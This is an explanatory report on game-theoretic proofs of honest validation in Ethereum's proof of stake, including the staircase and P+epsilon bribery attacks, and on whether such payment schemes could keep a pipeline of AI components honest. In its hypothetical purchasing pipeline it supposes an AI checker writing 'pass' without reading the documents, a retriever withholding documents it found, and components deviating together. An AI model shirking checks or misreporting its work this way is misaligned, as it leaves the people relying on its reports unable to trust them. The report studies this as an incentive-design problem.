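# Bayesian Nash equilibrium and incentive compatibility in proof-of-stake validation, and whether they justify paying AI agents for honest reports

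## What do equilibrium, incentive compatibility and attestation mean?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central administrator. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators deposit money (their stake) and receive payments for proposing new blocks of transactions and voting on the blocks that others propose. Each signed vote is an attestation. If a validator provably breaks certain rules, for instance by signing two conflicting votes, the protocol destroys part of its stake, which is called slashing. Ethereum, which moved to proof of stake in 2022, is the leading public example and has more than a million validators.

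Validators are mostly strangers to one another, and no authority can order them to behave, so payments have to keep them honest. A few researchers have tried to prove that they do, using tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who know things the rule-maker does not. If payments can keep anonymous validators honest, perhaps similar payments could do the same for AI models that are trained by different developers and chained together. Whether the proofs also apply to AI models depends largely on what they assume about the players.

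### Games with private information

John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 gave game theory a way to handle players who know different things, the Bayesian game. Chen and Golab (2024), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Validator Strategies in Ethereum 2.0*, use the standard definition, which has five parts, $(N, A, \Theta, p, u)$:

- $N$ is the set of players.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$.
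- $\Theta_i$ is the set of possible types of player $i$. A type is whatever the player privately knows that affects payoffs, such as a cost, a valuation or an observation.
- $p$ is the common prior, a probability distribution over all combinations of types. Every player accepts the same $p$ before learning its own type.
- $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, a number that depends on everyone's actions and everyone's types.

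A strategy $s_i$ is a complete plan: it names an action for each type the player might turn out to have. Write $\theta_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except $i$. A set of strategies $s^*$ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(s_i^*(\theta_i),\,s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i}),\,\theta\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,\,s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i}),\,\theta\big).$$

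The left side is what the player expects from following the plan, averaged over its beliefs about the others' types. The right side is what it expects from doing something else while everyone else keeps to their plans. At an equilibrium no player, whatever its type, can gain on average by changing its own behaviour alone. (Two players who change together may well gain. The condition does not cover them.)

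Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), works through a simple example. A seller values an object at \$0 or \$80, a buyer values it at \$100 or \$20, and each combination is equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. Honesty is not an equilibrium under this seemingly fair rule. If a seller whose true value is \$0 reports it honestly, the object sells at \$10 or \$50, for an expected profit of \$30. By claiming \$80, the same seller loses the sale to the low-value buyer but sells to the high-value one at \$90, which raises the expected profit to \$45.

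### Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility

A set of rules is incentive compatible if following them, or reporting truthfully under them, is each player's best strategy. "Best" can have a strong or a weak sense, and an auction illustrates the strong one. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Roughgarden, 2016) begins the formal study of the subject with single-item auctions.

Three bidders value a painting at 40, 65 and 90. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their valuations, the third bidder wins, pays 65 and gains 25. No other bid would earn that bidder more, because any bid above 65 still wins at a price of 65, and any bid below 65 loses the painting and the gain of 25. The bidder who values the painting at 65 would have to bid above 90 to win, and would then pay 90 and lose 25. The bidder who values it at 40 would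 lose 50 by doing the same.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let $B$ be the highest bid among the others. A bidder with valuation $v$ can only choose between winning at price $B$ and not winning, and wants to win exactly when $v$ exceeds $B$. Bidding $v$ achieves this for every $B$. So truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, and the bidder needs no beliefs about them.

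Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, requiring only that honesty be best on average, given the player's beliefs, when the others are honest too. Myerson changes his trading plan to meet this condition. If exactly one of the two traders is eager (a seller at \$0 or a buyer at \$100), the mediator now recommends the sale with probability only 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader a margin of \$20. The seller at \$0 then expects \$33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so honesty is only just an equilibrium. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

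It is also fragile in a way the second-price auction is not. Suppose the seller at \$0 learns, before reporting, that the buyer has reported a value of \$100. Honesty now yields \$50, while lying yields five-sixths of \$80, about \$66.67. Myerson notes that his plan works only if the two traders talk to the mediator separately. A chain of AI models violates that condition by design, because later models read what earlier ones wrote.

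Mechanism designers settle for the weaker property because the stronger one is often out of reach. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, recounts how Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy mechanism is dictatorship, in which one pre-selected participant always gets its favourite outcome. Auctions avoid this result because money is simply added to or subtracted from each participant's payoff. Elsewhere the field moved to constraints that hold only in expectation, which are easier to satisfy.

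### The revelation principle and the right to stay away

Now suppose the winner of the painting pays their own bid. Bidding truthfully then gains a bidder nothing, even if they win. If each bidder believes that the other two valuations are independent draws, uniform between 0 and 100, there is an equilibrium in which everyone bids two-thirds of their valuation. (Against two such rivals, a bid $b$ wins with probability $(3b/200)^2$, so the expected gain for a bidder with valuation $v$ is proportional to $(v-b)\,b^2$, which is largest at $b = 2v/3$.) The bidders with valuations of 40, 65 and 90 bid about 27, 43 and 60.

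An auctioneer could get the same result from honest bidders by asking for their valuations, giving the painting to the highest bidder, and charging that bidder two-thirds of the reported valuation. She now does the shading that the bidders used to do, so they have no reason to shade again. This is an example of the revelation principle, which says that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, one in which players just report their types, where truthful reporting is an equilibrium and the outcomes are the same. To prove it, suppose a player of type $t$ sent message $m(t)$ in the original equilibrium, and let the new mechanism treat a report of $t'$ as the message $m(t')$. If a player could gain by falsely reporting $t'$, they could already have gained by sending $m(t')$ in the original mechanism, so the original would not have been an equilibrium.

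The principle assumes that the players were already optimising, and it does not rule out other equilibria of the same mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants may end up in a worse equilibrium than the one the designer intended.

Voluntary schemes must also satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that nobody be worse off for taking part. In Myerson's plan, it caps the eager trader's margin at \$20, because a buyer who values the object at \$20 will not pay more. For a validator, expected rewards must cover the cost of the machine and of the money tied up in the stake. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a fully efficient way to pay for public goods with truthful reports, but it violates the constraint because some people, once they know their own type, would rather stay out. It therefore works only where participation is compulsory.

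### Truthful reporting and obedience

Myerson includes two requirements in incentive compatibility. When a plan depends on what people privately know, they need a reason to report it honestly. Economists call this problem adverse selection. When a plan depends on hidden effort, people need a reason to carry out the action it prescribes, a problem called moral hazard. The rest of this report calls the two properties truthful reporting and obedience.

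Incentive compatibility can concern whether players follow instructions, even when they have no private information to report. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, borrows an example from Robert Aumann that amounts to the following. Two players each either push or yield. If both yield, they get 4 each. If both push, they get nothing. If one pushes and the other yields, the pusher gets 5 and the other gets 1. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with equal probability, and privately tells each player only its own part. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or push. If the other obeys, yielding and pushing are both worth 2.5 on average, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to push knows that the other has been told to yield, so it expects 5 from pushing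 and 4 from yielding. The plan is therefore incentive compatible, which here means only that each player does as told if the other does.

Most results about proof of stake are of this kind. In Chen and Golab's model, a validator's type is its role in a given slot, block proposer or voter, which the protocol assigns by lottery. Its action is to keep its machine online or switch it off. *Incentive Compatibility of Ethereum's PoS Consensus Protocol*, by Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, compares an "obedient" strategy, which follows the protocol, with a "cunning" one, which builds on an older block to push newer blocks out of the chain and capture their rewards. It calls the protocol incentive compatible if obedience is a Nash equilibrium. The question in these models is whether the validator's owner will run the software as prescribed. An attestation resembles a report, since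 the validator states which block it takes to be the latest, but the standard software computes that answer from public messages.

Someone who wants honest reports from AI models needs both properties, and neither guarantees the other. For example, a payment may make honesty the best policy for a model that has already done a check requiring effort, but be too small to make the check worth doing.

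### How attestation works

Ethereum's own documentation, in *Attestations*, and Chen and Golab's summary describe a cycle that runs roughly like this.

1. Time runs in slots of 12 seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. For each slot the protocol draws one validator as proposer. It also spreads all validators over the slots of the epoch as attesters, so that each votes once per epoch.
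2. The proposer adds a block to the chain. Because blocks can branch, it needs a rule for choosing where to build: take each attester's latest vote, weight it by stake, and at every fork follow the branch with more weight behind it. The block at the end of that path is the head.
3. The slot's attesters each sign a vote that names three things: the head, the checkpoint at the start of the current epoch (the target), and the most recent checkpoint that already has enough support (the source).
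4. Selected attesters, about 16 in each committee, merge identical votes under a single combined signature. The next proposer puts the merged votes into its block.
5. When validators with at least two-thirds of all stake vote for the same target, that checkpoint becomes justified. When two-thirds then vote with it as their source, it becomes final, and nobody can reverse it without sacrificing a great deal of stake.

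Each of the three parts of a vote earns its own reward if it is correct and arrives in time. A vote that enters the chain in the next slot can earn all three. A later vote loses the head reward, and after five slots it loses the source reward too. It can still earn the target reward for as long as a block can include it, which is until the end of the following epoch. A validator that misses a source or target vote is penalized by the amount it would have earned. Missing a head vote or failing to propose a block costs it only the reward. According to *Part 2* of the technical handbook eth2book.info, the penalties apply to source and target votes that are missing, late or wrong, so a wrong source or target vote costs about as much as not voting.

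Slashing is a separate and much rarer punishment. Ethereum's *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three offences that trigger it: proposing two blocks for one slot, casting two conflicting votes, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one and so in effect rewrites history. The signed messages are the evidence for each offence. A validator with 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) loses 0.0078125 ether at once and leaves the network over 36 days. It incurs a further penalty on day 18 that grows with the total stake slashed around the same time, so a validator that offends alone loses little, while those in a coordinated attack can lose their whole stake. If more than four epochs pass without a final checkpoint, the protocol also gradually reduces the stake of absent validators until those still voting hold two-thirds of the total again.

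The protocol has no outside record of which block was the head, so it counts a vote as correct, and rewards it, when it agrees with the majority of other validators. Agreement is the goal here because the network has to settle on one chain, and if two-thirds of the stake agree on a block, that block is the right one. The truth of an AI model's factual claim, however, does not depend on how many other models repeat it.

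These rules may change slightly. Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026) reports that Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will make the division of labour between those who propose blocks and those who assemble their contents part of the protocol. In late November 2026, the upgrade still had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

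### A pipeline of three components

Suppose a purchasing department uses a pipeline of three AI components, each from a different developer, to find out whether a supplier's safety certificate is still valid. The retriever searches the files and passes on some documents. The analyst reads them and states a claim with a confidence, say "valid until March, 80 per cent". The checker compares the claim with the documents and reports pass or fail, and the department acts on the result.

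In a Bayesian game, the retriever's type includes the documents it found but left out, the analyst's type is how likely it really thinks the claim is to be true, and the checker's type is whatever it noticed. Truthful reporting concerns whether they disclose this information. For a stated confidence, economists use a proper scoring rule, a payment under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating its true belief. Obedience concerns effort, because the retriever can search two folders or twenty, and the checker can read the documents or just write "pass". A lazy pass and a careful pass look the same from outside, and the department may not learn for months, if ever, whether the certificate was valid.

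To carry a proof from validators to this pipeline, one has to carry its assumptions too. Four of them do most of the work.

1. Players maximise expected payoff. Myerson says outright that his traders are risk-neutral and seek the highest expected profit, and Chen and Golab model validators as rational agents who do the same. For a person or a firm with money at stake this is a tolerable approximation. For a trained model it is an empirical claim, and training may have produced something else.
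2. Players share a prior. In Chen and Golab's game the prior covers only who becomes proposer, and a public lottery fixes it. The pipeline's prior would have to cover how often files are out of date and how often analysts err, and nobody publishes those odds to the components.
3. Players act alone. An equilibrium excludes gains from one player's deviation, and Pavloff and colleagues explicitly leave bribery and collusion between proposers and attesters out of their analysis. Components from different developers might still deviate together, without any agreement, if they tend to make the same mistakes.
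4. Players value only the payment. A validator's owner can spend ether. It is much less clear what a payment is to an analyst model, or whether the model also favours some outcomes over others, such as the department keeping the supplier.

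## What has been proved about honest attestation?

To attest honestly, a validator must keep its machine running so that it votes, and must vote for the block that the protocol's rule selects. Chen and Golab prove that keeping the machine running pays, in a model where a running machine always votes correctly. Pavloff and colleagues prove that voting by the rule pays when messages arrive on time, in a model where everyone always votes. Neither model lets the validator choose both whether to run its machine and which block to vote for.

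### Staying online

Chen and Golab's game lasts one slot. Each validator learns its role and then, without seeing what the others do, either stays online and does its job correctly and on time, or goes offline for at least one epoch and does nothing.

The proof that staying online is best goes through four cases.

1. Everyone else is online. An online proposer earns the proposer's reward and an offline one earns nothing, since Ethereum does not fine a missed proposal. An online attester earns the attestation reward and an offline one pays the penalty.
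2. The validator is the proposer and some of the others are offline. If a third or more of them stay away for long enough, the drain on absent validators' stakes begins (the "inactivity leak"). Proposers keep earning during a leak, so the comparison is the same as before.
3. The validator is an attester and some of the others are offline. Without a leak, nothing changes from case 1. In a leak, an online attester earns nothing, but an offline one loses stake, so being online is still better.
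4. The validator chooses at random. Its expected payoff is then an average of the online and offline payoffs, which cannot be higher than the online payoff alone.

Staying online is therefore a validator's best choice in either role, whatever the others do. Chen and Golab call it an ex ante dominant strategy, meaning that a validator can choose it before learning its role. All validators staying online is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because staying online remains each validator's best choice when the others do the same. The Bayesian part of the model contributes almost nothing to this result, because the prior over roles multiplies both sides of each comparison by the same probability, and any other prior would lead to the same conclusion.

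### The payoffs in numbers

Chen and Golab take an example from the handbook at eth2book.info, with 500,000 validators who have each staked 32 ether. The protocol first computes a base reward for each ether staked. In gwei, which are billionths of an ether, it is

$$b=\frac{10^9\times 64}{\sqrt{32\times 10^9\times 500{,}000}}\approx 505.96.$$

A validator with 32 ether can expect about 16,191 gwei per epoch over the long run. The protocol allots 54/64 of this to the three parts of an attestation, 8/64 to proposing blocks, and 2/64 to occasional service on a committee that helps lightweight software follow the chain.

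| Part of the vote | Share | Reward (gwei) | Penalty for missing it (gwei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 14/64 | 3,542 | 3,542 |
| Target | 26/64 | 6,578 | 6,578 |
| Head | 14/64 | 3,542 | 0 |
| All three, before rounding | 54/64 | 13,661 | 10,119 |

(The handbook's figure for a full attestation is 13,635 because the base reward is rounded down to 505.) A year has 82,125 epochs, so an attester who never misses a vote gains about 1.12 ether a year, and one who misses every vote loses about 0.83.

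A proposer earns about 30.4 million gwei for including a slot's attestations in a block, more than two thousand times the reward for one attestation, but an average validator in the example proposes only about five blocks a year. Chen and Golab's formula for the proposer's reward uses the number of attesters in a whole epoch, while the handbook uses the number in one slot, which would make their reward 32 times too large. This doesn't affect their conclusion, which requires only that the reward be positive.

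Later upgrades have changed only some of this. The Pectra upgrade went live on 7 May 2025, according to Figment's *Pectra Upgrade FAQ*. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for the consensus part of Pectra, raises the limit on ether that counts towards a validator's rewards from 32 to 2,048 for validators who opt in. The initial slashing penalty for a standard validator is now 0.0078125 ether. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* explains that it was 1 ether before Pectra. But the specification's list of changed reward constants includes neither the factor of 64 in the formula nor the weights of the votes. A proposal called *electra issuance specs* would have altered the formula and cut the base reward in the example by about a third, to 343 gwei, but it is not among Electra's listed features.

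The total amount staked matters more than any of these changes, because the base reward is inversely proportional to its square root. With a million validators staking 32 ether each, a full attestation earns about 9,660 gwei, and the penalty for missing one is about 7,155 gwei.

### The saving that the proof leaves out

Chen and Golab ask whether validators gain by going offline to save money. But they subtract the same cost per epoch whether the validator is online or offline, so going offline saves nothing. The attester only compares a reward with a fine, and attesting is better however small the reward. In this model, attesting would still be the better choice if the protocol paid one gwei per epoch and fined nobody, even if the electricity cost far more than that.

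The repair is to define $k$ as the cost a validator avoids by switching off for an epoch, excluding anything it pays either way. Let $R_P$ be the proposer's reward, $R$ and $P$ the attester's reward and penalty, and $L$ what an absent attester loses in a leak.

| Situation | Payoff online | Payoff offline | Staying online is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | $R_P-k$ | $0$ | $R_P>k$ |
| Attester, no leak | $R-k$ | $-P$ | $R+P>k$ |
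| Attester, leak | $-k$ | $-L$ | $L>k$ |

In the ordinary case, the reward and penalty together must exceed the cost saved. In the example they total 23,780 gwei, or nearly five cents for 6.4 minutes of work if ether costs \$2,000. In that time, a 100-watt machine uses about a third of a cent of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Switching off for a few minutes doesn't recover the cost of the computer or its set-up. So Chen and Golab's conclusion is very probably right for Ethereum, but it depends on prices, and their theorem doesn't establish it.

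The corrected condition also holds when rewards depend on how others vote, which they leave out. According to the handbook, the protocol scales each attestation reward by the share of stake that cast the same vote, but does not scale the penalty. If only two-thirds of the stake votes the same way, the reward drops to about 9,107 gwei, but the total at risk is still 19,226 gwei. An attester can also lose the head reward through no fault of its own if the next slot's proposer, who isn't a player in a one-slot game, is offline and doesn't include the vote in time.

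The cost model distorts the separate question of whether to become a validator in the first place. Chen and Golab state that the attestation reward exceeds the validator's cost per epoch, but they count the entire 32-ether deposit as an expense, spread over the validator's years of service, although the validator can withdraw it. At 1.12 ether a year, attestation rewards would take more than 28 years to cover the deposit. The real cost of the deposit is what the money could have earned elsewhere. The handbook puts the average return from all duties at 4.16 per cent a year in the example, before transaction fees, so the participation constraint holds for people whose return, after paying for the machine, is at least what they could earn elsewhere.

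### No room for a false vote

The larger gap for honest reporting is that no player in this game can lie. A validator's owner might alter the software to vote for a block of the owner's choosing, but the model doesn't include that action. Chen and Golab also deliberately leave out slashing, because they study why validators take part, not how the protocol deters attacks.

Sources differ on whom a validator must agree with to earn the reward. Chen and Golab define a correct vote as one for the same block as validators with at least two-thirds of the stake. In the handbook, a vote is correct if it matches the view of the proposer who includes it, and the reward lasts only if that proposer's branch wins. Under either definition, the payment resembles peer prediction, which pays for a report according to how it relates to other people's reports.

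In the purchasing department's pipeline, staying online corresponds to a checker returning some verdict. Chen and Golab's game has no equivalent of reading the documents first.

### Building on the right block

In the model by Pavloff and colleagues, validators choose which blocks to support. In each slot, the proposer attaches its new block to any earlier block, and then all the attesters must vote simultaneously, each for any block they like. Proposers always publish at the start of their slot, so the model excludes timing games in which a proposer gains by waiting.

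An attester earns $x$ for a perfect attestation. The payoff depends on how soon the vote enters the chain and whether the head vote is right. The amounts in gwei are for the example of 500,000 validators.

| Vote enters the chain | Head vote right | Head vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the next slot | $x$ (13,661) | $20x/27$ (10,119) |
| Within 5 slots | $20x/27$ (10,119) | $20x/27$ (10,119) |
| Within 64 slots | $6x/27$ (3,036) | $6x/27$ (3,036) |

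The fractions come from the vote weights. A perfect attestation earns 54 parts, and one without the head vote earns 40, or 20/27 of the total. A vote that arrives after five slots earns 26 parts for the target but loses 14 as a penalty for the source, leaving 12, or 6/27.

A correct head vote earns 3,542 gwei, but only if the next block includes it. In this model, a head vote is correct if it names the block on which the next proposer builds, provided that the next proposer's own block survives. The attester is in effect paid to predict what the next proposer will do. If it expects the next proposer to skip the latest block, it earns more by skipping that block too, even if the protocol's rule is to vote for it. Voting by the rule is best only if the attester can expect the others to do the same, so it can at most be an equilibrium, whereas staying online was best whatever the others did.

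Proposers have a stronger temptation to deviate from the protocol than attesters do. A proposer earns one-seventh of what attesters earn for the votes in its block, plus transaction fees, but gets nothing if the block drops out of the chain. A proposer using the "cunning" strategy would build on an older block to capture the votes and fees in the latest one.

Usually this would fail, because the latest block has votes behind it and the new one has none. But Ethereum gives a block that arrives in the first four seconds of its slot a temporary bonus equal to 40 per cent of one slot's votes. Developers added this "proposer boost" against attackers who keep two branches of the chain level so that neither becomes final. It also helps a greedy proposer. Let $w_f$ be the votes for the branch that the rule picks, $w_g$ the votes for a rival branch (zero if the rival has no blocks yet), $a$ the number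 of attesters per slot, and $\rho$ the boost as a fraction of $a$. The proposer can switch the chain to the rival branch when

$$w_f-w_g\le\rho a.$$

In the example there are 15,625 attesters per slot, so the boost is worth 6,250 votes. In a synchronous network, where messages always arrive in time, all 15,625 votes go to the latest block and arrive before the next slot. The boost is too small to overcome that lead, so a proposer who tries to push out the latest block fails and earns nothing. Following the rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which is the positive result of Pavloff and colleagues for synchronous networks.

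Suppose that delays have scattered the votes and the latest block leads its rival by only 5,000 votes. The next proposer builds on the rival, and the boost puts its block 1,250 ahead. The rule now favours the new block, so the slot's obedient attesters vote for it, and the proposer keeps the captured fees and votes. Pavloff and colleagues show that the cunning strategy is the proposer's best response when everyone else is obedient, so obedience is not an equilibrium after a period of delays.

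Honest attestation soon becomes an equilibrium again. The rival branch started 5,000 votes behind and has gained 15,625, so it now leads by 10,625, which is too much for the next proposer's boost to overturn. In general, the lead after one such switch is at least $(1-\rho)a$, which exceeds the boost of $\rho a$ whenever $\rho$ is below one half. With $\rho$ at today's 40 per cent, one proposer may profit from breaking the rule after a bad spell, but everybody after that does best to follow it. Pavloff and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium in their analysis reaches a round after which nobody deviates, and they call the protocol "eventually incentive-compatible".

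With a boost of one half or more, the model behaves oddly. If attesters obediently follow the rule, the chain can bounce between two branches, with each proposer building on the block from two slots back. A proposer gains from this only if

$$\frac{f_{k-2}-f_{k-1}}{2}\ge\frac{ax}{27},$$

where $f_{k-2}$ and $f_{k-1}$ are the fees that arose two slots and one slot earlier. In the example, the older fees must be higher by about 0.016 ether. Since fees cannot fall by that much in every slot for ever, the bouncing ends. If the attesters are cunning too, it never starts. They vote for the block on which they expect the next proposer to build, so a proposer who breaks the rule can find itself without votes. Here self-interested attesters keep proposers in line better than obedient ones do.

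These results are much closer to honest reporting than Chen and Golab's, but Pavloff and colleagues compare obedience with only one clever way of cheating. They also assume that once the delays are over, every message reaches everyone instantly. Nobody in the model has private information, because everyone can see the votes, check whether the rule was followed, and work out from the chain who will propose in each slot.

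### Near-equilibria and the size of the reward

Some designers settle for slightly less than an equilibrium. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, a player who deviates alone may gain, but never by more than a small amount $\delta$:

$$u_i(s_i,s_{-i}^*)\le u_i(s^*)+\delta\quad\text{for every player }i\text{ and every strategy }s_i.$$

"Ouroboros: A Provably Secure Proof-of-Stake Blockchain Protocol" (2017), which introduced the protocol family behind Cardano, proved that honest behaviour is an approximate Nash equilibrium if honest participants hold a majority of the stake. In such an equilibrium, a validator can gain at most $\delta$ by deviating, so a validator who would have to spend more than $\delta$ on rewriting the software loses money by doing so.

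Fahad Saleh's 2021 economic model addresses a different concern, known as nothing at stake. Signing a block takes almost no resources, so when the chain splits, a validator could support every branch and collect its reward on whichever one wins. According to Chen and Golab's summary, Saleh concludes that a proof-of-stake system should require a large minimum stake and pay low block rewards. People who hold a lot of the currency want transactions to settle quickly, and a low reward leaves them little to gain from prolonging a split.

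A higher reward can only strengthen the case for staying online in Chen and Golab's game, because there is only one chain on which to earn it, but it can make things worse in Saleh's game, so proof of stake doesn't safely support paying more for honesty. Saleh's validators also have a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on the payment rule, because they own the currency that a lasting split would damage. An analyst model in the purchasing pipeline owns nothing that loses value when the department buys from an uncertified supplier.

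### A game with real secrets

The types in Chen and Golab's game are roles assigned by a public lottery. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, study a game in which types include private information. Holders of a currency choose whether to run a validator that also takes other people's stake (a pool), delegate their stake to someone else's pool, or stay out. Everyone can see how much each holder has, but only the holder knows what running a pool would cost them and how much they value staying out, perhaps because they find delegation a nuisance or have other uses for the money. Each holder's stake, cost and value of staying out are independent draws from a distribution that everybody knows.

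The designer would like small holders to delegate and not to open pools of their own. To make sure of this, delegating has to pay at least as well as running a pool alone, but the designer doesn't know anybody's costs. Kiayias and colleagues get round this with a publicly known lower bound on costs, $c_{\min}$. If a pool with stake $s$ and no delegators receives $\rho(s,0)$ from the system, running it alone at cost $c$ earns the holder

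$$\alpha(s,c)=\frac{\rho(s,0)-c}{s}$$

per unit of stake. The scheme pays all delegators the rate $\alpha(s^*,c_{\min})$, where $s^*$ is the largest stake that anyone delegates.

In the version that Kiayias and colleagues simulate, a pool without delegators receives 1 per unit of stake, and costs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the largest delegator has a stake of 20, the rate is $(20-0.4)/20=0.98$. If this holder's true cost is 0.6, running a pool alone would earn only 0.97 per unit. Nobody who delegates wants to leave, whatever their cost, but the system may pay 0.01 per unit more than necessary. Economists call this overpayment an information rent, and a designer who could see the costs could avoid it.

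Pool owners need enough delegated stake to cover their costs, but not so much that the pool hits a cap on its rewards while they still owe every delegator the full rate. Kiayias and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the total stake on offer lies between the sum of the pools' minimum needs and the sum of their capacities. They then simulated 1,000 holders, of whom those with a stake of at least 30 ran pools, and found such an equilibrium in 496 of 500 random draws. The number fell to 449 in a variant with much steeper rewards for the owner's own stake.

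This still isn't quite a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The theorem shows that, once the types have been drawn, some arrangement exists in which nobody gains by moving alone. But which holder delegates to which pool can depend on everybody's costs, so a holder could not plan their choice in advance knowing only their own type. Kiayias and colleagues also assume that nobody splits their stake among several false identities.

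Participants in this game don't report their costs. The scheme avoids having to learn these private costs by paying as if they were as low as possible. This is often sensible, but it doesn't help a department that needs to know what its retriever found in the files.

### Incentive compatible with what?

*Honest Bids ≠ Incentive Compatibility*, a 2025 post on the Ethereum Research forum, argues that many papers by Ethereum researchers show that participants bid honestly and then call the mechanism incentive compatible, without specifying the outcome it is meant to produce. Economists call this missing piece a social choice rule, which specifies the outcome that should follow from each combination of participants' private information.

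The second-price auction has probably encouraged the habit of treating honest reporting and good outcomes as the same thing. When each bidder knows what a painting is worth to them, honest bidding produces a good outcome because the painting goes to the person who values it most. But an auction can have one without the other if one bidder's valuation depends on what the others know. A seller with private costs also makes it harder to get both, because the mechanism then has to draw out the seller's information as well as the buyers'.

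The post is about auctions and transaction fees. It applies only in part to work on attestation, where incentive compatibility means that validators have an incentive to follow instructions. Chen and Golab specify the instruction (stay online), and so do Pavloff and colleagues (follow the fork-choice rule), so neither paper misuses the term. But a proof that validators follow instructions does not show that the instructions produce a good outcome. That requires a separate argument about the protocol, such as showing that validators who all follow the rule end up with a single chain.

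The purchasing department would need a similar argument. Its three components could all report honestly, with the retriever passing on the two documents it found, the analyst stating 80 per cent and the checker confirming that the claim matches the documents, and the certificate could still have been revoked in a letter that nobody opened. Before designing payments, the department has to decide what it wants to happen for each combination of things the components might know, including how far the retriever should search before the other two start.

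## Where do the proofs about attestation stop holding?

Chen and Golab, like Pavloff and colleagues, compare following the protocol with a few alternatives that one validator could choose alone. Validators could still end up doing something else because a group can deviate together, an outsider can pay for votes, a validator can have an option that the model leaves out, or the same rules can have more than one equilibrium. Researchers have found an attack or a counterexample for each of these cases. There is also evidence from 2023 to 2026 about whether validators choose one deviation, publishing blocks late.

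### Deviating together

*Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2024) describes a "staircase attack" that makes the protocol penalise validators who follow every rule, even when all messages arrive on time. The attack exploits the source, the part of each vote that names the latest justified checkpoint. The attackers make the correct source change after many honest validators have voted.

1. The attack starts in an epoch whose first proposer belongs to the group. This proposer holds its block back until the end of the slot, so the slot's honest attesters name an older block as their target. Once the new block appears, it becomes the epoch's checkpoint, and later proposers can't include votes with the old target. One in 32 honest validators pays a penalty.
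2. For the rest of the epoch the group hides its own votes. If it holds a third of the stake, the usable honest votes come to at most 64.6 per cent, just short of two-thirds, so honest validators don't yet treat the new checkpoint as justified. The group's last proposer in the epoch packs the hidden votes into a block and hides that too.
3. In the next epoch, honest validators go on naming the older checkpoint as their source. Partway through, the group publishes the hidden block. Its votes lift the newer checkpoint over two-thirds, and everyone's software drops the branch that lacks it. Votes on that branch that named the older source can never enter the chain.
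4. The group repeats the trick in the following epochs. About half of the honest validators pay a penalty each time, and the attackers pay none.

In a test network of 1,000 validators, a group with 29.6 per cent of the stake could sustain this attack indefinitely and wipe out honest validators' income from attestations. On a network of Ethereum's size, then 900,000 validators, a limit on votes per block hinders the attack. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a modified attack by a group with 33 per cent of the stake would have an 80.25 per cent chance of continuing from one epoch to the next, and would leave honest validators with 28.9 per cent of their fair share. They reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation in April 2023, and a change that took effect in March 2024 has made the attack much harder to sustain.

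Chen and Golab's comparison still favours staying online during the attack, because an absent validator pays the penalty in every epoch and an obedient one pays it in about every second epoch. But the participation constraint fails, because a validator who earns nothing does better to withdraw the stake and leave. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes the general strategy, in which an attacker reduces other validators' revenue, even at some cost to itself, to make them drop out. As they leave, the attacker's share of the stake grows, and with more than one-third the attacker can stop the chain from finalising blocks.

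### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An outsider can change the game by offering money, without changing the protocol. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits Andrew Miller with an example of an attack on systems that pay people for agreeing. Suppose participants vote 0 or 1, and everyone who votes with the majority receives $P$ while the rest receive nothing. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) describes an attacker who wants the result to be 1 and promises $P+\varepsilon$ to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

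| A voter's choice | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote 0 | $P$ | $0$ |
| Vote 1, no bribe on offer | $0$ | $P$ |
| Vote 1, bribe on offer | $P+\varepsilon$ | $P$ |

Without the bribe, each voter wants to be with the majority, so everybody voting 0 and everybody voting 1 are both equilibria. With the bribe, voting 1 is better whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. Everybody then votes 1, and the attacker never has to pay the bribe.

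The attacker needs to show that it could pay. With 100 voters, $P=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it can owe the bribe to at most 49 voters, so a deposit of 539 is enough to overturn a vote that pays out 1,000 in rewards. The voters could make the attacker pay by agreeing that 60 of them will vote 0 and 40 will vote 1, which would earn them 1,040 in total. But each of the 60 would get 11 instead of 10 by breaking the agreement.

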